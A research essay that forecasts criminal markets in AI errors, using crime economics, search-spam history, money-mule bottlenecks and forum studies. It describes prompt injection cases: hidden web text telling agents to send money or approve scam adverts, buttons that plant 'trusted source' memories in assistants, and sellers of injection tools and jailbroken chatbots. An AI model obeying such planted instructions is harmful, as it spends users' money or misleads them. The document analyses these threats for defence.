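Anderson and colleagues, as summarised by Hughes and colleagues, treat a new online crime much like a start-up company and divide its growth into six stages. The list applies these stages to one AI error, in which a chatbot recommends a fraudster's fake shop.

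1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Chatbots take information from the open web, and people buy from shops they recommend.
2. Barriers to entry keep most people out. The fraudster needs a convincing site and a way to get chatbots to mention it.
3. Pathways to scale turn an experiment into a business. The fraudster could imitate hundreds of brands or sell the method to others.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth. The fraudster has to keep accepting card payments and move the money before a bank takes it back.
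5. Weak defence lets the growth continue. The chatbot's developer, the hosting company and the bank may each see only part of the fraud.
6. Saturation sets a hard limit. The number of shoppers is finite, and a chatbot names only a few shops in each answer.

A crime can stall at any stage, and a lone fraudster may hit the cash-out bottleneck on the first sale. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal start-ups have a harder time than legal ones because they have no major outside investors, news of useful methods spreads poorly, and nothing protects them from predatory competitors. Many experiments therefore fail before they grow, and the successful ones take a long time to mature.

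### How spammers exploited search engines

Search-engine spam is the closest precedent, because an industry grew up around the predictable mistakes of a ranking algorithm. Google's early method treated a link from one site to another as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from popular sites. It couldn't reliably distinguish a genuine link from one created to influence the ranking.

Spammers took advantage of this with link farms, groups of websites that exist mainly to link to each other and to the site they promote. New sites carried little weight, so some spammers broke into established ones and added their own links or pages. Thomas and colleagues list a site's search ranking among the things criminals can extract from a hacked computer, along with passwords and card numbers.

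Cloaking, which means showing search engines and visitors different pages, helped hide the fraud. The search engine's software found a harmless page full of relevant text, while shoppers who clicked on the search result reached a shop selling counterfeit goods. The owner of a hacked site might see only the normal page and notice nothing.

Google responded by changing how it ranked sites. Its Panda update in 2011 demoted sites with thin or copied text, and its Penguin update in 2012 targeted artificial links, so links that had helped a site could now harm it. Many operators switched to methods that looked more natural, such as buying links on real sites or reviving abandoned web addresses that still had a good reputation. The updates made spam more expensive, but Google still had to judge quality from signals that other people could manipulate.

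Operators also changed what they advertised. Thomas and colleagues mention GR, a search-spam botnet whose operator promoted several kinds of product at once and switched between them as the market changed. Criminals could likewise use one AI error for several kinds of fraud, so a forecast based only on the first may underestimate how much money the error can bring in.

More recently, AI has reduced the income from search spam. From 2024, forum users complained that their sites were earning less, and they blamed the AI summaries above Google's search results and the chatbots people were using instead of Google. Hughes and colleagues found that spammers responded by using language models to write more pages. One suggested filling hundreds of pages by turning public listings of doctors into sentences. Results were mixed, and spammers still had to work hard to avoid poor rankings. After a Google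 update in March 2024, one user asked how anyone still had a growing blog written entirely by AI.

Spammers can't easily make up for falling income by producing more pages. If each page earns a tenth of what it used to, a spammer needs ten times as many to earn the same amount. When every spammer does this, the extra pages compete for the same visitors and each earns even less.

### From search results to chatbot answers

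Some search spammers are now trying to influence chatbots, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. In one discussion quoted by Hughes and colleagues, a forum user recommended getting a brand mentioned on Reddit and Quora. Another claimed to own over 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot used on one subject, but said this had not yet increased traffic. Search spammers already run large numbers of social media accounts and know how to build a good reputation on Reddit, so they can start more easily than newcomers.

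A chatbot's answer usually names fewer shops than a page of search results, and the shopper may never see the alternatives. Each recommendation is therefore worth more to a fraudster, but there are fewer to get. Podqi's test of chatbots' shopping advice found risky sites among the recommendations, so some fraudsters are already being recommended, whether or not they tried to manipulate the chatbots.

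Companies have also tried to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Many assistants store facts and preferences about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a button for summarising a page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

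Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and, in one case, computer security. Free tools for adding the buttons to a website help explain how the practice spread.

These figures are counts of attempts and don't show how many succeeded. Microsoft reports that the requests worked better on some assistants than others, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the problem in its own assistant, Copilot. The article's examples of serious harm, such as a business ruined by bad investment advice, are hypothetical. Planted memories are also harder to spread than misleading web pages, because each one affects only the person who clicked, while a web page can influence the answers many people receive.

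The involvement of real businesses still matters for a forecast of crime because they create demand for tools that fraudsters can reuse. One of the requests promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. A supplier who manipulates chatbots might make a living from ordinary companies before any fraud becomes profitable. Something similar happened with fake popularity on social media. Thomas and colleagues report that in 2012 YouTube removed more than 2 billion views from music videos controlled by Sony and Universal, though the removals do not show who had paid for the views.

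### The shortage of money mules

Customers who pay a fake shop by card and receive nothing can dispute the charge. According to Thomas and colleagues, victims are more likely to have a way to recover their money when a scheme is closer to outright theft. A criminal therefore has to get the money beyond the reach of the bank or card company before the victim complains.

Criminals who steal from bank accounts often use money mules, some of whom believe they have a real job processing payments. The thief transfers money from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule withdraws it as cash or forwards it in a way the bank can't reverse. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the first transfer and the mule owes the money. Florêncio and Herley, in their work on stolen bank passwords, argue that the mule therefore often ends up paying for the theft.

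They also argue that thieves run short of mules long before they run short of passwords. A mule is useful only until the bank notices, so thieves constantly need new ones. This would help explain why stolen passwords are so cheap.

Suppose a gang's attack on AI shopping agents could produce 3,000 fraudulent payments a month. The gang recruits 50 money mules a month, and each handles four payments before the bank closes the account, so the gang can cash out only 200 payments a month. Recruiting ten more mules would add 40 payments, while doubling the attack's success rate would add none. A forecaster can estimate the capacity of each step, and the smallest figure limits the whole business.

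AI can help criminals recruit money mules by writing job adverts and answering applicants. If criminals learn to fool automated identity checks, they may also be able to open accounts without mules. But banks can still close accounts that receive money and immediately send it on, however the criminal obtained them. Cryptocurrency payments avoid the problem of reversal, but many victims don't own any cryptocurrency, and the criminal may eventually need to exchange it for ordinary money.

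Payments by AI agents could also weaken this bottleneck. If a bank decides that customers have authorised whatever their agents buy, it may refuse to reverse a fraudulent purchase. Criminals would then have more time to move the money and need fewer disposable accounts. Refund rules could therefore affect the size of the trade as much as the agents' security does.

### When more criminals bring in no more money

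Even with plenty of mules, a fraud eventually runs out of victims. Suppose that all the fake shops that chatbots recommend can together bring in at most $100,000 a month after cash-out, and that each shop costs $1,000 a month to run. A hundred fraudsters with one shop each would only break even, so others would have no reason to join.

Now suppose that AI tools halve the cost of running a shop. The market can support 200 fraudsters, but they still take $100,000 between them. Victims would lose no more than before, so an analyst who counted fake shops would be wrong to conclude that the problem had doubled. Defenders would still have more work, with twice as many sites to find and remove.

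The limit will rise if more people shop through chatbots, or if lower costs make it worthwhile to imitate small brands that fraudsters used to ignore, and it will fall if shoppers become more suspicious. Hughes and colleagues found that saturation had causes both inside and outside the criminal market. Spammers reduced one another's income by producing more pages, and Google's AI summaries left fewer visitors for all of them.

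### Two scenarios for AI and crime

Hughes and colleagues set out a high and a low scenario for how far AI could change online crime. In the high one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, software does most of the work of a criminal gang, and its makers sell it on forums as a source of passive income. They call the low one "Vibercrime", from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Criminals then work somewhat faster, but their business models stay largely the same.

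| | Stand-Alone Complex | Vibercrime |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Runs much of a crime with little supervision | Helps with code and routine tasks |
| What people still do | Maintain the tools and respond to defenders | Most of the work, including checking AI-written code |
| Effect on the market | Fiercer competition for servers, payment services and customers | More small sellers with unreliable products |
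| Likely trade in AI errors | One product finds, tests and exploits errors | Specialists sell separate parts |

The last row is an inference from the earlier forecast of which jobs would become services. Hughes and colleagues present the Stand-Alone Complex as a way to think about automation, not as a prediction. Even in that scenario, they expect criminals to still need human labour, because improvised tools are unreliable and both defenders and rivals keep changing their methods.

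In the Vibercrime scenario, one skilled programmer could maintain many more projects and work for several groups. Beginners could also enter the market, but many would sell software that they didn't understand and that was full of security flaws. In forum posts up to mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues found modest signs of both scenarios.

A gang sold as software would still need money mules and victims. A thousand buyers of the same product would compete for both, so the market might saturate sooner than it would with human gangs. Someone who could profitably run a thousand copies would also have little reason to sell them, unless running the software was risky or cashing out was the difficult part.

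### What stronger agents change

Recent tests suggest that agents can now do some of the technical work the Stand-Alone Complex would require. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than one the institute had used in April, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and gives the following results.

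| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models tested their own theories about the network and wrote or fixed the software they needed. The institute saw no such behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

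The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Many real companies could notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

At $168 a run, however, attacks on companies could be profitable even if most failed. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds and the criminal keeps half of what the victim loses. Each success costs $16,800 on average, so the criminal breaks even when the victim loses $33,600. If 1 in 10 succeeded, a loss of $3,360 would be enough. These success rates are invented, and the test gives little basis for estimating real ones because every run attacked the same unwatched network. But the calculation shows how a cheap agent could make smaller companies worth attacking individually.

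Criminals can't simply buy these models without safeguards, but they may not have to wait long for an open-weight equivalent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute analysis that found open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that gap held, an open model could match the GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026 between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

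Attackers are already using weaker agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This fits the agency's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is likely to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

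Zero Energy tested only break-ins, but an agent that can form and test hypotheses could probably search for systematic AI errors too. If agents made most errors as easy to find as the package names that AI models invent, even errors that last only a week could become worth exploiting, and criminals would have less reason to buy information about errors from specialists. Developers can use the same agents to find and fix errors first, which would shorten the time criminals have to profit.

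Stronger agents therefore make it easier for criminals to start and expand, but they don't supply many more money mules. If agents steal more bank logins than criminals can cash out, the surplus will mostly lower the price of logins. Growth is more likely in crimes that don't depend on mules, such as ransomware whose victims pay in cryptocurrency. Criminals can also steal accounts with AI companies and use them to run more attacks, without turning anything into cash first.

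## Testing the forecast against observed crime

The forecast so far is based mainly on older crimes. If it is right, criminals should by now be selling accounts and ready-made attacks for use against AI systems, and people who find valuable errors should be keeping them secret or selling them privately. Most of the evidence up to late 2026 is adverts and attempted attacks, which don't prove that anyone lost money.

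### What criminals discuss on open forums

The broadest evidence of what criminals say to each other about AI comes from Hughes and colleagues. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads probably had little to do with AI, because one matching post was enough to include a thread and some search terms, such as "model", are common words.

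The researchers chose 3,203 threads to read closely. They took 300 at random from across the forums and years, and another 300 from groups that software had sorted by topic. They used a language model to search for discussions of vibe coding and of hacking done the same way, which produced the other 2,603. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About four-fifths of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but they would have been misleading on their own because they were nearly all about vibe coding. The random threads showed more common uses of AI that the model had missed.

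Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little change in how most crime works. Criminals used chatbots to fix code and write text. Experienced programmers benefited more than beginners, who did better with ready-made scripts. AI made the most difference in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

The researchers found no discussion on the forums of practical ways to exploit the AI systems that legitimate companies had adopted. Members came closest when they talked about badly made websites that people had built with AI, but these have ordinary software flaws. They discussed attacks on business chatbots only as news. In late 2025, one member hesitated to use an attack because it was unclear whether bots would process the text or just copy the page. This may have been an early experiment with prompt injection.

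Finding no discussion of such attacks in 300 random threads does not rule out a trade in them. If 1 per cent of all the threads, or nearly 1,000, had discussed such attacks, a random sample of 300 would still have missed them about one time in twenty. The 20,000 further discussions make a trade of that size much less likely, but the 13 search terms could also have missed some of it. For example, a thread about fooling a shop's "refund bot" might contain none of them.

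Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. They saw criminals adopt Claude widely for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Many people announced a project they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

The extension provides less evidence about attacks on AI systems. Hughes and colleagues report no practical exploitation in the data up to December 2025 but make no such claim for 2026. A language model also picked 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had already shown that this method favours discussions of coding.

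Open forums are also a poor place to look for well-organised criminals. The study leaves out invitation-only groups and people who deal privately, and some trade may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Hughes and colleagues answer that if criminals had succeeded, guides and tools would normally have appeared on the open forums. This is a good argument about methods that many people can use at once, but a weaker one about errors whose finders have a reason to keep quiet.

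The data also predate the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hughes and colleagues suggest that criminals may have had few AI systems worth attacking, because most companies had not yet succeeded in putting agents to work. They expect new criminal markets if companies do succeed. Their study is good evidence that open forums had no sizeable trade in attacks on AI systems by the end of 2025, but it can't rule out such a trade in 2027.

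### The market in AI access

Criminals have an active market in AI itself, where sellers offer accounts with ordinary chatbots, jailbroken versions of them, and models that never had guardrails. Buyers mostly want these as tools. This market is still a partial test of the forecast, because sellers of jailbreaks have to package a systematic error.

This market formed quickly. Hughes and colleagues summarise 2023 work by Lin and colleagues on 212 services that sold criminals access to language models. These services relied on only eight underlying AI services. Lin and colleagues used the criminal services to produce phishing emails, phishing websites and basic malicious code, so at least some sellers delivered a working product. These results are now mainly of historical interest because models and guardrails have changed a great deal.

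Sellers of criminal chatbots often added very little to existing models. In 2024, people who said they had developed one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions. They had built it on GPT-J, an old open model, and said that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves. The forum study that Dupont co-wrote similarly found in 2025 that very few members had successfully adopted a chatbot made for crime.

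Ordinary access now seems to be the steadier trade. Much of it involves API keys, which are codes that let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, or a share of somebody else's account. Two of these sellers were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other members. Endorsements are weak evidence, since a seller can write them from a second account.

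Some of this access is stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on forums. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models their owners have left exposed, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The owners lose money, but the thefts depend on a person's failure to protect a key or a server, not on a mistake by the model.

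Stolen access could still make exploiting AI errors cheaper. In the earlier example, if the $100 a day spent on attempts all went on AI use, a stolen key would raise the daily profit from $400 to $500, minus the cost of the key. More importantly, stolen access could make an attack worth trying even if it succeeded too rarely to cover its usual costs.

### Real products and frauds on buyers

Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the leaked source code of one of these services, which researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined. The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. Its answers came from public articles on computer security. The advert had promised automatic network scanning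 and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

Services of this kind cost between $60 and $700. If this one charged within that range and each customer paid once, it took in between $12,000 and $140,000. Its victims were its own customers, and an analyst who believed its advert would have been wrong about what they could do. Counting everyone registered would also have made the paying market look twenty times larger than it was.

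Luciferus, a subscription that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, is a more genuine product. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test confirms only that the service answers such requests.

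The rest of the advert is less reliable. The seller claims to have its own model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open Qwen model. The price is also uncertain, since the forum advert lists $35 to $75 a month and the service's website lists $22 to about $47.

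The forecast also missed the possibility that when developers fix errors quickly, some sellers may stop trading in errors instead of selling subscriptions to new ones. Luciferus suggests this because a seller who starts with an unrestricted open model never has to replace a jailbreak that a developer has fixed, and so can offer a steadier service.

Buyers can't rely on a familiar name either. The original WormGPT, a widely reported criminal chatbot, closed in August 2023, but the security company Rapid7 describes how its name has survived as a criminal brand. Rapid7 adds that there is little independent evidence of what GhostGPT, a similar product, can do. Even the simpler trade in accounts includes fake offers. The market in AI access is real, but counts of adverts or product names overstate what it delivers.

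### Hidden instructions on web pages

Prompt injection is easier to observe than most attacks on AI systems because some attackers leave their text on public web pages. Google looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. Software searched for typical phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the purpose of each match, and people checked the results. Many of the first matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

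Most of what remained was crude. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, while others told them to stay away or promote a business. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but even these looked mostly like pranks or experiments. Google reports no losses and saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

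Google also found that malicious cases rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no starting number, so this could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The percentage shows growing interest in prompt injection but is little help in judging how common it is.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted planted instructions from a slightly earlier period. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two other search services, which scan for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

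| Aim of the instruction | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Improve a reputation or promote something | 1,521 |
| Extract secret data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than the total because some instructions had several aims. Few of the instructions look like theft, and the researchers' list of aims has no category for stealing money. Many site owners wanted to stop programs from collecting their pages, and 48 of the instructions tried to promote job candidates, much as the doctored CV did.

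Just 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a separate investigation by the security company Forcepoint, which thinks templates shared across sites suggest organised tooling. Examples from Khodayari and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for many of the templates. The most common one, found on 373 hosts, tells an AI system to return random numbers. Few people would pay for that, so site owners probably copied it from each other. Shared wording is good evidence that a method has spread, but not that anyone sold it.

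Old instructions often stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of some of the pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an instruction. When they showed 100 of the instructions to 13 models in a simple test, small models obeyed at most 8 per cent of the time and closed commercial models less than 1 per cent. An instruction can therefore stay on a page for years without affecting any important agent.

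Both searches were more likely to find pranksters than professional thieves. They looked for known phrases, mainly in English, missed most social media, and could not detect pages that show an instruction only to an AI agent. A careful thief would avoid familiar wording and hide from web archives, so the results are crude partly because of the method.

### Attempts to make agents pay

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its own monitoring data and describes about a dozen cases. Several were direct attempts to get money. In one, the attackers told agents to send them $5,000, and in others they tried to make agents donate, buy running shoes or take out a subscription. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites whose hidden text tries to push agents into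 making cryptocurrency payments. Neither account shows that any agent paid.

The most convincing criminal case was a page that sold "military" sunglasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI advert reviewer to approve it. The motive is clear, because an advert that fails review can't bring in victims. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real AI advert reviewer. Even if shoppers lost money to the page, the hidden text may have made no difference.

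### Attack tools, packages and add-ons

The closest match to the forecast comes from closed forums. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the security company Proofpoint, describes sellers who advertise prompt injection tools from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations or web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations could be especially useful to a thief because some appear in a calendar before the owner accepts them, and an AI assistant may read them at that point.

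A criminal who lost half the proceeds when cashing out would have to steal $300 a month just to pay for the subscription. Proofpoint has no evidence that anyone has done so. It calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. One tool puts its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an AI system might never process. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch to AI targets while deceiving people still works well.

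These adverts don't contradict Hughes and colleagues, who studied open forums, but they show that a trade can start in places their study couldn't cover. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) spread the news in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's research, so it isn't independent evidence.

Criminals don't need to buy a tool to exploit the package names that AI models invent. The most direct evidence that somebody has tried is a malicious package that Churilov found under one of these names. The package proves that somebody prepared an attack, but not that an AI model led a programmer to install it. Hughes and colleagues mention the technique only as a possible threat.

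Agents can also load add-ons, which give them new tools or instructions. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious add-ons in public software collections. Some of the suspicious ones may prove harmless. Of the malicious ones, only some would exploit an AI error, such as an agent choosing a bad add-on or obeying hidden text in its description. A count of malicious add-ons also includes cases where a person installs one that contains ordinary malware and the AI has made no mistake.

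Criminals have reason to be interested in add-ons. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw forum members request and advertise AI "skills", a common name for such add-ons. People looking for free or cheap ones are an obvious target for other criminals, as users of free phishing kits were.

### Where victims lost money

| Activity | What investigators found | Did victims lose money? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on web pages | Thousands, mostly pranks or attempts to protect a site | No losses reported |
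| Hidden requests for payment | Several sites | No payment confirmed |
| Scam page aimed at advert checkers | 24 attempts on one page | Possibly, but not because of a confirmed AI error |
| Prompt injection tools | Adverts from about $150 a month | No victims reported |
| Invented package names | A few registered, at least one for malicious code | Not established |
| Malicious add-ons for agents | A big rise in suspicious and malicious ones | Not established |
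| Fake phone numbers in AI answers | Travellers who rang fraudsters | Yes, thousands of dollars |
| Stolen AI access | Keys and exposed models in criminal use | Yes, but without an AI error |

The clearest losses from an AI error came from a simple fraud that Couch-Friedman describes, in which AI systems gave travellers fraudsters' phone numbers. The fraudsters only needed to get a false number into material that the AI system read. They did not have to take control of an agent or know which model the victim used. This fits the earlier expectation that wrong addresses and phone numbers would be easier to profit from than invented package names. But there is no evidence that the fraudsters bought the method from a specialist.

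The lack of reported losses elsewhere doesn't prove there were none. Someone whose agent makes a bad purchase may blame the shop and never learn of the hidden text. A company whose refund system approves false claims may count them as ordinary fraud, and if it finds the cause, it has reasons to keep quiet. Lenient refund and claims decisions are therefore the largest gap in the evidence. They looked promising for criminals in the earlier comparison, but a search of public web pages would never find them.

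### Do security companies exaggerate?

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such crime. Hughes and colleagues argue that these companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. If so, a forecaster who relies on their reports could overestimate how much of this crime is occurring.

Unit 42's article gives some support to this view. One heading describes the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advert review, although according to the text below it, no such attack has been confirmed to succeed. The article also rates attacks by the attacker's intent, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no AI system that reads the page could carry it out. The article recommends Palo Alto Networks' products.

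In reports on criminal adverts, both the seller and the security company may exaggerate because both want customers. Sophos guards against this by stating that it did not test the tools it describes. One of its examples is a forum post worded almost identically to a public post about the same tool from a day earlier. Sophos also concludes that many sellers use AI as a marketing label.

Measures of discussion have a similar weakness. Pogorelec reports that the security company Bitsight saw a 67 per cent rise in criminal talk about AI agents. But in the data that Hughes and colleagues collected, discussion of AI products often rose after the release of a new model. A rise in talk may therefore reflect news of a release, and is weak evidence of how many people have profited from an attack.

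The argument is much weaker against the basic facts. Khodayari and colleagues, academic and independent researchers with no security product to sell, found thousands of planted instructions. The study that Dupont co-wrote reached a sceptical conclusion even though security companies had collected its forum data. Google has mixed incentives because it wants to show both that it takes the threat seriously and that its AI products are safe.

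Security companies' admissions also deserve some trust. Neither Proofpoint nor Unit 42 reports a proven theft, though one would have made a better story. The companies can see things that academics rarely can, such as customers' email and closed forums, so ignoring them would leave a forecaster with no evidence of the injection tools. A forecaster can reasonably accept that they saw the adverts and attempts they describe, and give less weight to their warnings about what will happen next.

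### The forecast, job by job

| Job | Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Mostly private deals | Adverts to hire prompt specialists, but no confirmed private sales | Unclear |
| Packager | Likely to be a separate trade | Jailbreak services and subscriptions to injection tools | Early support |
| Tester | Unlikely to be a separate trade | No independent testers seen | Weak support |
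| Supplier of accounts or traffic | Very likely to be a separate trade | Active trade in accounts, keys and proxies | Strong support for accounts, none for traffic |
| Operator | Recruited only on commission | No such recruitment seen | Untested |
| Cash-out specialist | Very likely to be a separate trade | No known link to AI errors | Untested |
| Guarantor | Usually part of a forum | Forums handle complaints about sellers of AI tools | Some support |

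The forecast for finders is hard to test because a successful private deal leaves no public trace. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime, including adverts for prompt engineers. This suggests that some criminals would rather pay for a person's time than buy a single discovery. That would make sense if they constantly need new errors to replace old ones, but the adverts may equally be seeking people to write scam messages.

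Packagers provide the best evidence of a new trade. The injection tools came out as subscriptions on closed forums, much as forecast. But they give the customer a finished email or file, whereas the forecast was that packagers would keep the attack on their own servers to prevent copying. If customers can reuse what they receive, sellers will struggle to keep charging $150 a month unless they regularly supply new attacks.

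The trade in accounts is the forecast's clearest success, but it was the easiest part to predict, since this trade would exist even if nobody exploited AI systems' errors. Sales of visits from AI agents that can spend money would support the forecast much more strongly, but there is no evidence of them yet.

The forecast for cash-out remains untested because there is little stolen money to follow. Some of the pages that Unit 42 found contained instructions for agents to pay through Stripe or PayPal. Both companies can trace an account's owner and freeze the account, so a professional thief would probably have chosen another payment method. The use of Stripe and PayPal fits Google's impression that many of the people who plant instructions are amateurs.

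The forecast was least accurate about who would use planted instructions first. It focused on criminals who buy from specialists, but most of the known instructions came from site owners who wanted to protect or promote something. They could copy an instruction for free and had no stolen money to move, so they didn't need a packager or a cash-out specialist.

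## Finding the chokepoint in a criminal supply chain

Criminals who buy the parts of a crime depend on the sellers, so a defender can use the same breakdown of jobs to look for a chokepoint, which is a resource that many criminals need, that few suppliers provide, and that is slow or costly to replace. The trade in AI errors is still too small to show where its chokepoints will be. But researchers found one in the trade in counterfeit goods that spammers advertise, and they recorded what happened when companies acted on it.

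### The four steps

1. List every resource the crime needs, from the first contact with a victim to the moment the criminal can spend the money.
2. Count the suppliers of each resource and estimate how much of the crime each one serves.
3. Estimate how long a criminal would take to replace a supplier, what the replacement would cost and how much income the criminal would lose in the meantime.
4. Ask who has the power to remove the supplier, how quickly they could act and whether they have a reason to.

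Counting suppliers is the easiest step to get wrong. The defender needs to count every company that would accept the criminals' business, including those they don't currently use. Nine in ten criminals may use the same hosting company only because it is slightly cheaper than a hundred others, in which case they can all move the next day.

The damage from losing part of a criminal supply chain depends heavily on how quickly and cheaply it can be replaced. Suppose a fake shop earns $1,000 a day. If its owner can replace a blocked web address in an hour for $1, losing the address costs about $43. If the owner needs two weeks to find another bank, losing the bank account costs $14,000, plus any money the old bank keeps.

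### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues compared the resources behind spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited a large sample of the sites and recorded which companies supplied the domains and servers. The three kinds of goods came from only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands, using a total of 69,002 domains.

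Visiting a site does not reveal which bank takes its money, so the researchers tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 of the payments were authorised. The card issuer gave them records that identified each shop's bank. With two exceptions, orders from the same programme went through the same bank, so a few dozen purchases could show which banks handled payments for tens of thousands of domains.

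| Resource | Largest suppliers in the study | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar, which sells domains | One registered almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 a domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One ran just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank | Three handled payments for over 95% of the goods | Thousands of banks, few of them willing | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

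The 95 per cent figure weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, not by its sales. If some programmes earned a lot from little spam, the three banks' share of the money could have been lower.

The study also shows that counting suppliers is not enough to find the chokepoint. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that suppliers of physical goods such as pills and watches were probably plentiful, while few banks would knowingly accept these merchants. Yet the orders went through 13 banks (or 14, in the paper's own table) and the physical goods came from 13 suppliers, so the counts alone would make the suppliers look like as good a target as the banks.

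They kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, mostly to others already on the list. Three large pharmacy programmes moved to a new bank. No other new bank appeared, which suggests that the supply of willing banks was small.

### Why a bank account is hard to replace

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the card details to its bank, known as the acquiring bank. That bank uses a card network such as Visa to ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. If the customer's bank agrees, it reserves the money and usually sends it to the acquiring bank within a day or so.

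Customers can dispute a payment many months after making it. If the shop has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank bears the loss, so it examines new merchants and charges risky ones more. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk online merchant might pay 10 per cent or more. The bank or payment company commonly holds back another 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months.

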